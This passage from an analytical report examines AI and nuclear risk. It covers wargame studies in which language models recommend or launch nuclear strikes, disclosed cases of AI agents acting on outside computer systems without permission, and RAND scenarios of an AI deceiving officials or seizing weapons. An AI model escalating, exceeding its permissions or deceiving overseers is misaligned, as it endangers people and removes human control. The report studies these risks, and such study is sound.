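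In that experiment, the model advises one side in the last round of a board game. Only its side has nuclear weapons, so a launch guarantees victory with no risk of retaliation. The instructions say that the leadership expects the model to win, and never mention civilians or morality. Touchent presented the choice as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

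A model's disposition therefore seems to be real but limited to particular kinds of crisis. A defence ministry that knows GPT-5.2 is cautious in one kind of crisis can infer very little about what the model will do in another.

### Is it the training text?

Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Models learn about nuclear strategy from published writing, which is full of threats, resolve and commitment but says much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments add to the imbalance by publicly exaggerating their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter others. They express their doubts mostly in private, so models can't learn from them. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about de-escalation, partly so that future models will be trained on it.

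Touchent's experiment, which mainly tested whether the language of the prompt would change the model's decision, gives this idea some support. In a scenario where its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese. When the sides were level, it launched 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. In Japanese it often mentioned the moral consequences or the millions of lives at stake, although the prompt mentioned neither. Much Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is about their victims, so one would expect this result if models draw on different texts in different languages.

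The evidence suggests but doesn't show that English strategic writing is the cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese than in English when its side was winning (13% of the time versus 53%), but in French and Portuguese it launched every time. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language. Telling Claude to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, even though the language stayed the same. Training text also can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on much the same public writing behave very differently.

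### Is it the game?

League and Dawson suspect that AI models may escalate because of how the games are designed. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. In the first game, the players chose their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the designers raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided both war and demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only in the third game, when the designers told the side with the new weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

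They ran each game only a few times, which they concede can't settle the matter. Their games also differed from Payne's in that players could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a list. A list with many kinds of nuclear attack may suggest that the designers expect players to use them.

The other experiments mostly fit the idea that goals matter:

| Experiment | What the model had to do | Result |
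|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a state in a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| League and Dawson, first two games | Set its own goals | No war |
| League and Dawson, third game | Settle the dispute on one side's terms | Nuclear use |
| Payne | Gain territory, often before a deadline | Tactical nuclear level in 95% of games |
| Touchent | Win against an opponent that couldn't retaliate | Four models launched at least 83% of the time in every condition |

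Something other than the goal could explain this pattern, because the experiments also differ in their models, available actions, length and scoring. The goal also doesn't fully determine whether a model escalates. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the same instruction to win as the other models in Touchent's experiment, but in English it never launched unless its side was losing. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one of Payne's scenarios, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although the scoring still rewarded escalation.

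The three explanations are probably all partly right. A goal such as winning seems to make escalation much more likely, and a model's training affects how strongly it responds. Governments can avoid telling an AI adviser to win at all costs, but they usually do want to settle a crisis on their own terms, and an official might well put that in the prompt.

### What better instructions can do

Elbaum and Panter show how much a user can change without any technical skill. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model that had less safety training than most, and ran each version ten times. Each action scored from −2, for a peaceful step such as opening peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack. With the original settings, the average score was 6.37.

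Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered this by 8%. Asking the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking its opponents lowered it by 28%. Asking it to think specifically about de-escalation, in an instruction of under 50 words, lowered it by 57%. Giving the model a task seems to have helped more than giving it information.

They also found that lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, reduced the average score by up to 48%. But a low temperature mainly makes a model stick to its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is a good one. In the crisis scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, Gemini was the most consistent model and also the one that recommended nuclear use most often.

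Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from one small model. Even with the best instruction, the simulated nations ended the 14 days with an average score of 6.5, down from 11.1 but still well above zero. Nuclear attacks fell from roughly six across the ten runs to none, but with so few events, the change could be partly due to luck. The experiment also didn't measure whether the nations achieved anything besides avoiding escalation. GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's open-ended games suggest that a very cautious adviser might do badly against a ruthless opponent, and officials might then stop asking it to be cautious.

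### What a game can show

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence about the models and not about how people would fight a nuclear war. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how well the games predict what a model would do when a real official consults it. In these games, a model is completing a fictional story, which the designers sometimes openly call a game. In real use, it might have classified documents, detailed instructions from a defence ministry and a user who argues with it. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that officials will use, because it may not behave like the underlying model.

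Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the current situation. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that did the same in a nuclear crisis would be applying past strategy, or past writing about strategy, to a situation nobody has faced before.

Games are much more useful for learning what changes a model's behaviour than for predicting how likely a war is. We can be fairly confident that goals, deadlines and the language of the reasoning can greatly change a model's advice, because researchers varied some of these directly and saw large effects. Neither 95% nor 2% is a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

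The results also go out of date quickly. The newest models in these studies, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer their developers' best. Later models might be more careful, or better at finding reasons to strike. The studies can't show a trend because each used a different game.

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate some of the explanations. It would use one fixed version of one model and a single scenario, and vary only whether the players set their own goals or receive them, and whether they choose moves from a list or write their own. With 100 runs of each of the four combinations, a rise in nuclear use from 30% to 50% would be very unlikely to be chance. If the players escalated only when they were given a goal, the results of earlier experiments would reflect the rules of the games more than the tendencies of the models.

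Researchers would have to repeat all four versions with several models to find out how much the choice of model matters. It would be harder to test the role of training text, but they could train one copy of a model with public weights on writing about coercion and another on an equal amount about ending wars, then have both play the same games. If the copies behaved alike, Panda and Reddie's explanation would look much weaker. Experienced officials should also play the same four versions, with the same goals and lists of moves. That would take far more time and money than running the models, but without it nobody can say whether a model escalates more than the people it would advise.

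## Whether people can catch a machine's error in time

A false warning or a reckless recommendation does no harm if somebody rejects it before forces act. Officials had time to do that when an AI-assisted report nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship. With a nuclear warning they might have only minutes, and dismissing a real warning could seem as dangerous as believing a false one.

### The minutes between a warning and a decision

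The American timetable is public in outline. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out what would follow a Russian missile launch:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Early-warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | Officials reach the president and any advisers they can find |
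| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president gives the order, and launch crews receive and authenticate it |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads start to explode in the United States |

The teams have about three minutes to make the first assessment. The radar check is more valuable because radars and infrared satellites work on different physical principles. A fault that makes a satellite detect rocket flames that aren't there shouldn't also make a radar detect warheads. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how the American system compares the two for this reason. But on Blair's timetable the radar result arrives only two to seven minutes before the president has to choose,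 and a president who decided early wouldn't have it.

Estimates differ on how long the president would have to decide. Blair allows seven minutes for deliberation. Knight-Boyle reports that experts expect less than ten minutes between the first notification and the decision. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to assess the warning and launch the missiles, which leaves two or three minutes at best to weigh the options.

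All three estimates assume that the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before they are destroyed, but the president doesn't have to. In Blair's timetable, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have landed. The Congressional Research Service points out that a president could delay the response because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines might survive. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* goes further and denies that the United States relies on launch on warning.

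The deadline is partly a choice. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) is a study Congress ordered on how to give presidents more time. It recommended keeping the option of a quick launch, on the grounds that it helps deter attacks. It also recommended making nuclear forces and communications more likely to survive an attack, so that a president would feel less need to launch quickly. More survivable forces seem the most reliable protection against a false warning, because a president who trusts the submarines to survive can wait to see whether anything explodes instead of relying on sensors that may be faulty.

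### How people recognised earlier false alarms

A little after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the bunker near Moscow that received the warning. It came at a bad time, when the United States was openly planning to put new missiles in Europe and NATO was organising a military exercise (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

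Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five, that he distrusted the satellite system, and that the ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also called the decision partly an educated guess, according to the AI Incident Database. Investigators eventually found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from cloud tops for missile launches. The Soviet military first praised Petrov, then questioned him repeatedly and reprimanded him for errors in his logbook, according to press accounts collected by the National Security Archive. An officer who knew of that treatment might be less willing to overrule the computer.

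In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine, though "easily" may be too strong. By Korobushin's account, the Soviet command treated an attack as confirmed only when radar had plotted the missiles' path, and there were no missiles for the radar to detect. But if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would have believed for several minutes that one was probably under way, and they might have put forces on alert or decided not to wait for the radar.

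The United States had a similar scare on 9 November 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes how a technician mistakenly put a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack into a computer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. The computer sent the simulated attack to command posts around the country as if it were real. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no sign of missiles and cancelled the alert, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Some of them had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter about the "tremendous danger" of the error in a letter quoted by UPI (2019).

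The next year, a failed computer chip produced more false warnings. On 3 June 1980, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. But the number of incoming missiles on the screens made no sense, jumping from 2 to 0 and then to 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, notes that accounts differ on the details. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, preparing to phone the president when he learned that a warning was false.

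People caught these errors because they could check the warning against other evidence, such as radar that detected nothing, or against their own idea of what an attack would look like. AI could make both checks harder. If a model combined the satellite and radar data into one confidence score, an officer might not notice that the radars had detected nothing. A model trained to produce believable estimates might also turn 2, 0 and 200 into a steady, plausible number. AI errors often look like ordinary answers, which makes them harder to spot than the chip failure, whose output looked broken.

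Petrov's reasoning could also have led him to dismiss a real attack, since a strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership might have used only a few missiles. An AI trained only on simulated mass attacks could make the same mistake.

### Why false alarms are most dangerous in a crisis

How far to believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it went off. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. If p is the chance of an attack before the alarm, then:

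P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p))

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

Nearly every alarm in the first row would be false, even though the system is so accurate, because a million peacetime checks would include about one real attack and produce about 1,000 false alarms. If a crisis raised the chance of attack to one in 1,000, a million checks would include about 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and raise 999 false alarms.

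The system produces false alarms at the same rate in peacetime and in a crisis. At one check a day, it would produce one about every three years, with about a 1.4% chance of one during a two-week crisis. But an officer who assumes that an alarm is false will be right 999 times out of 1,000 in peacetime and only half the time in the crisis. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders have good reason to take it seriously. The 1979 alarm came at a calm moment, which helped people doubt it.

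The response to a false alarm can also make the crisis worse. If bomber crews board their aircraft, as American crews did in 1980, the other side may detect the activity and conclude that an attack is more likely. Its officers would then have more reason to believe their next alarm.

A second sensor can greatly reduce the uncertainty. Suppose a radar is just as accurate as the satellite system and its errors are independent. If the satellites raise an alarm in the crisis and the radar then finds nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 50% to about 1%. If the radar also reports missiles, the chance rises to 99.9%. But this helps only if leaders wait for the radar and its errors are in fact independent. If the same model processed both sets of data and made the same mistake with each, the second report would add no information, and officials would believe the chance was 99.9% when it was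 still 50%.

The false-alarm rate might also rise in a crisis, when rivals disperse missiles, jam sensors and fly unusual patrols. A machine-learning system trained on simulated attacks could be especially prone to this. If the rate rose to one in 100, an alarm in the same crisis would be right only about 9% of the time, but officials who relied on the peacetime rate would still put the chance at 50%.

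### Experiments on how people use machine advice

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* implicates automation bias in incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result.

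Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians. The civilians were 25 or younger, had attended university, and came from an earlier survey in nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received a recommendation that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer after seeing it.

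In the easier rounds, people could check the AI's recommendation against a guide. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues' main figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are about half as large because they also count trials in which the AI was right.

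Cadets and civilians looked about equally prone to algorithm aversion, with rates of 44.4% and 45.1%, but both rates are probably far too high. The cadets' rate is based on 516 trials, which is close to the number of easy rounds in which they got any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). So it seems to count cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' advantage, since West Point teaches them about AI and decisions with serious consequences. But the training wasn't randomly assigned, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it made the difference. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can do a task themselves are usually harder to mislead. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice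 rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets switched 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% of the time when told its testing wasn't finished. They treat this as good calibration, since officers should trust a well-tested system more. But in the experiment, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If a military exaggerated how well it had tested a system, careful officers might be misled because they took that claim into account.

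In a larger study, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which describes the study's two experiments, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. More detailed information closed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limits.

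According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations. Greater willingness to accept the AI's recommendations isn't enough to show this. If an explanation makes people accept right and wrong recommendations equally often, it removes their aversion without helping them catch errors. Simulations run for the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that people may also sometimes not take an AI's information into account at all.

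These experiments are evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But the participants knew that researchers were watching, and their choice differed from a warning officer's. Refusing to approve a strike is usually the cautious option. An officer who receives a missile warning and fears missing an attack may think it safer to pass the alarm on, so the same caution could lead the officer to go along with the machine.

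A system's reliability can also make its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Warning officers, who rarely see an alarm, would have little practice in disagreeing with such a system. Experience may not solve this, since one study found that experienced pilots were more likely than less experienced ones to miss a problem the automation hadn't flagged.

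Commanders can also order people to trust a machine. Kahn and colleagues think the first reports that Israeli officers spent only seconds on each target from the Lavender system were probably wrong. They think the way the system was used reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, training individual officers to be more sceptical wouldn't have changed much, because commanders had set the tolerance for error.

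### Acts that no government ordered

Officials may also have to interpret a harmful act that no government ordered. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond their tasks and acted on real outside computer systems without permission. Anthropic described its cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), and Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The direct harm seems to have been small, but the incidents show that the people responsible may find out late. In one case, a government learned of an intrusion about three months after it happened, according to Information Age (November 2026).

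A military agent that did the same to a rival state's air-defence network could cause a crisis. The rival would see an intrusion that came from the other state's computers and used its tools. If the government that deployed the agent replied that its software had acted alone, it would be giving the same excuse a guilty government would give.

Erskine and Miller worry about automated replies to cyberattacks, among other cases. Such a reply could turn one agent's mistake into an exchange of attacks between two states before either had found out what happened.

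An adversary or a third party could also cause a false warning deliberately, by hacking an early-warning system or feeding it false data. Faking a convincing satellite feed for 15 minutes, while jamming the radars that would have shown it was false, might be enough to affect the decision.

Deepfakes are easier to make but probably less dangerous to a warning system. During the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, a doctored video appeared to show Pakistan's chief military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and some Indian news organisations repeated the claim. A government can check such a video against its own intelligence, and neither side is known to have changed its military plans because of this one. The greater risk is that a fake makes the public demand retaliation, or that officials who have seen many fakes dismiss a real message from the other side.

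In 2025 RAND ran an exercise in which players acted as senior American officials during a crisis caused by AI-driven cyberattacks. The players did not know at first who or what was responsible. The right response depends on the attacker. A threat of retaliation might stop a government, but it would not stop an agent that had escaped its owner's control. To shut down such an agent, the United States might need help from the country it first suspected.

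### What American and Chinese experts propose

American and Chinese security experts described a similar danger in an unofficial dialogue in September 2026. In their scenario, reported in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation. The American or Chinese government then has only minutes to decide whether the other attacked it.

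In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that the two governments should let only people start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, as well as protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for very different amounts of autonomy.

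These rules would cover more than the 2024 promise about nuclear launches, because they apply to attacks that could cause a false warning or blind a command system. But a rule that only people may start such attacks wouldn't stop an agent that breaks rules. It could even make an accident harder to explain, since a victim who trusted the rule would conclude that somebody had ordered the attack. The rule would need technical limits as well, such as keeping cyber agents off any network from which they could reach a nuclear system.

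Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, similar to the channel that American officials announced before the September summit (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would answer in time. Chinese officials refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Freeman writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

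A hotline with a delay of days would be useless for a missile warning, but it could still help with a cyber incident if both governments were willing to wait. Evidence that the government responsible had not ordered the attack would help more than reassurance. That government could shut down the agent while the victim watched the intrusion stop, then hand over records of its instructions to the agent. A government that had ordered the attack could fake the records, but stopping the intrusion would also mean giving up the access it had gained. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

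### Whether AI could expose false alarms

AI might also have caught some of the errors that people nearly missed. Even simple software could have flagged a missile count that jumped from 2 to 0 to 200. A model given the positions of the sun, the clouds and the satellite might have recognised the reflection that set off the Soviet false alarm in 1983. It could compare every sensor within seconds and show a duty officer which ones disagreed. Chambers and colleagues similarly recommend better tools for presenting information to a president, so that people spend less of a short deadline working out what is happening.

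The case for using AI this way is strong, especially if the model can cast doubt on alarms but can't raise them. But fewer false alarms don't necessarily mean fewer mistaken launches. Suppose the warning system in the earlier example has an AI checker that dismisses 90% of false alarms and 1% of real ones. In the crisis with a one in 1,000 chance of attack, an alarm that gets past the checker is real 91% of the time instead of 50%.

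Suppose a leader will launch only if an attack is at least 80% likely. Under the old system, a single alarm would never be enough to make the leader launch. With the checker, the leader would launch whenever an alarm got through, including the one false alarm in every 10,000 checks that the AI failed to catch. The warnings are much more reliable, but the chance of an accidental launch has risen from zero. The leader could avoid this by demanding more certainty as the system improved, or by using the AI to gain time for the radar check.

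Testing could show which effect is larger. A military could run the AI beside its existing warning system for several years, without letting anyone act on the AI's results, and count the false alarms from each. Rare errors would be hard to measure this way. To show with 95% confidence that the AI makes fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 checks, testers would need about 30,000 checks without a false alarm, which would take about 82 years at one check a day. They would also need recorded or simulated sensor data, which might not resemble a real crisis.

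Testing the officers would be easier. They could work simulated shifts with and without the AI, facing attacks as well as false alarms modelled on those of 1979, 1980 and 1983. Researchers would tell some officers that relations were calm and others that war seemed close, and would make the AI wrong in some runs. They would record how many false alarms the officers accepted as real, how many attacks they dismissed and how long each decision took. If trial results were independent, about 435 false alarms in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share accepted.

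The crisis results would matter most. If the AI helped officers reject more false alarms when war seemed close, without making them miss more attacks, that would be good evidence that it makes accidental war less likely. If it helped only in calm conditions, it could have a high average score while making the most dangerous mistakes more common. The United States and China could also test a hotline by staging an unannounced mock incident and timing how long it took to reach someone with the authority to answer.

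## Whether such a war could end or permanently cripple humanity

If nobody catches a false warning in time and a large nuclear war follows, most of the world's people will still be alive the next day. Their survival after that depends mainly on smoke and food. Brian Toon, one of the scientists who first described nuclear winter, roughly compared the causes of death in the abstract for a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, and fallout about a tenth as many. Environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, which would be close to everyone. But Toon says estimates of total deaths range from nobody to the whole population of the Earth.

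### From fires to famine

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review that the US Congress ordered, describes how a nuclear explosion can cause a firestorm. The heat from the explosion can ignite things kilometres away, and the blast wave smashes buildings and starts more fires. If there is enough to burn and the weather is right, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries soot very high.

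How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain and settling remove it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, where air hardly mixes vertically. There it absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and keeps the soot aloft, while the ground below gets darker and colder. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), an overview written for a United Nations panel, the cooling would begin within weeks and be worst two to three years after the war. Crops would ripen late or not at all, and rainfall would decrease.

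The smoke would also damage the ozone layer, letting in more ultraviolet light. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports climate simulations in which a fairly small war in the tropics did as much damage as a larger one between the United States and Russia. Jehn thinks the extra ultraviolet light would harm crops only after the most severe wars.

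The best-known death tolls come from a 2022 model of the world's food supply. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could kill everyone, cites its headline results: more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. Three of the model's scenarios show how much the size of the war matters:

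| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot in the stratosphere | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

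In the model's mildest case, the world's main crops supply about 7% fewer calories, and in its worst, about 90% fewer by the third or fourth year. Of the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion that the model uses, about a billion people would still have food after two years even in the worst case, roughly as many as were alive in 1800. More could die later, because the cold would last about a decade. Australia would do much better than most countries because its wheat would keep growing.

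The National Academies' largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the 4,400 in the model's worst case, a US–Russian war. Each weapon in that war produces about 34,000 tonnes of soot, compared with about 94,000 tonnes for each of the 500 weapons in the larger India–Pakistan war, partly because a country that uses thousands of weapons on cities soon runs out of large, dense cities. Halving the number of warheads might therefore cut soot by less than half, because it would mostly spare the targets that would have produced the least soot.

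The Academies also assumed that each country would fire only half its stockpile and keep the rest to defend itself against others. An automatic system that fired everything after a country's leaders died would make that assumption false. This is probably the clearest way delegation could make a nuclear winter worse.

### The dispute over soot

The National Academies' committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It mainly identified where knowledge is weakest. Climate models are good enough to give a reasonable estimate of the cooling from a known amount of soot in the stratosphere. Scientists know much less about the fires that would produce the soot, and about how ecosystems and societies would respond to the cold. They lack good data on the flammable material in modern cities, and existing fire models represent rubble and dense streets poorly.

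These uncertainties multiply. The soot in the stratosphere is roughly:

soot = material burned × share that becomes soot × share that reaches the stratosphere

If the best guess is 40 million tonnes, but each of the three factors could be half or double its estimate, the true figure could be from 5 million to 320 million tonnes. That range runs from the mildest case in the table to more than twice the worst.

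Scientists at American nuclear weapons laboratories have generally made some of the lower estimates of nuclear war's effects on the climate. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), a Los Alamos study, found only small, short-lived temperature changes after a regional war, mostly around the Arctic. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same kind of war, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. The smoke affected sunlight for about four years in these simulations, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work. Wagman and colleagues stressed that the result depended heavily on how much fuel the cities contained and what the smoke was made of.

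The research on both sides has weaknesses. Jehn points out that other scientists can't easily get the Los Alamos data and code, so they can't reproduce the result. The Los Alamos team also simulated dry smoke plumes, but Tarshish and Romps (2022) later found that water vapour condensing in a plume releases heat that helps lift soot into the stratosphere. Most of the alarming studies come from a small group around Alan Robock at Rutgers University and reuse the same climate simulations. Critics accuse the group of choosing overly pessimistic assumptions.

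Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the scientists' disagreement follows who employs them. Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests. If he was right, a first strike makes little sense, but the laboratories benefit from a strategy that includes one. This possible conflict of interest is a good reason to insist on open data, but it isn't evidence about how much soot a war would produce. Sagan's argument also applies mainly to attacks on cities. A strike on silos and on launchers hidden in forests might produce far less soot, so fear of nuclear winter may do little to deter the disarming strikes that better tracking could make possible.

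A large war against cities would probably cause serious cooling, since the reassuring studies looked at only 100 small weapons. How serious is still very uncertain, and published estimates of the chance of nuclear winter range from zero to certainty. The UN panel for which Jehn wrote expects to report in 2027, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) describes its assessment as still under way in November.

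### How much food people could still produce

The 2022 model's death tolls depend heavily on its assumption that countries stop trading food. In the model, the larger India–Pakistan war would still leave enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops they now feed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared the food equally around the world. That is very unlikely, but it implies that most of the 2.5 billion deaths in this scenario would result from how people distributed food.

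After a US–Russian war there wouldn't be enough conventional food to share. People would need resilient foods, which don't depend on normal sunlight and temperatures. They could grow seaweed, move hardy crops to warmer regions, build simple greenhouses, and raise edible microbes in tanks. According to Jehn, Rivers and colleagues (2024) modelled a world that adopted these foods quickly and kept trading, and concluded that this could prevent many, potentially all, of the famine deaths.

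That result shows what is physically possible. Jehn, who wrote the overview with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes resilient foods, concedes that almost nobody has studied how trade and cooperation could continue after a nuclear war. In the 2007–2008 rice crisis, a much smaller shock, governments restricted exports to protect their own people. The world stores about nine months of food, so new production would have to grow very fast. Losing fertiliser and pesticides could cut harvests by up to 70%, and part of that loss would add to the losses from cold. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from the explosions and overwhelm governments when people needed them most.

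No one knows how well crops would grow in the dim light of a nuclear winter. Researchers at ALLFED and Pennsylvania State University are running the first growth-chamber trials.

The existential risk depends less on whether 1 billion or 5 billion people starve than on whether some societies stay organised. If a few countries kept their farms, power stations and universities running, they could help others rebuild once the sky cleared.

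### RAND's search for a route to extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines the most extreme outcome, human extinction. As Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was clearly able to kill every human being, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

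The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways RAND considered that AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could deliberately include AI in the decision, an AI could deceive officials with false messages or sensor data, or an AI could take control of weapons without permission. None of these led to extinction in RAND's analysis, because of the limits of the weapons. People live in too many places for the world's roughly 12,000 warheads to hit them all. Firing every warhead at the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

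The asteroid comparison offers limited reassurance, because the impact wiped out about 75% of known species and a smaller disaster could still be dreadful. Toon uses it as a warning, since the impact's physical effects on the environment were similar to those of a nuclear war, but larger. The better argument for survival is that people can store food, move and plan, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species.

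RAND found it easier to imagine extinction from engineered pathogens, which it couldn't rule out, and from the secret manufacture of a few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. In every case, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. It would also have to hunt down isolated survivors.

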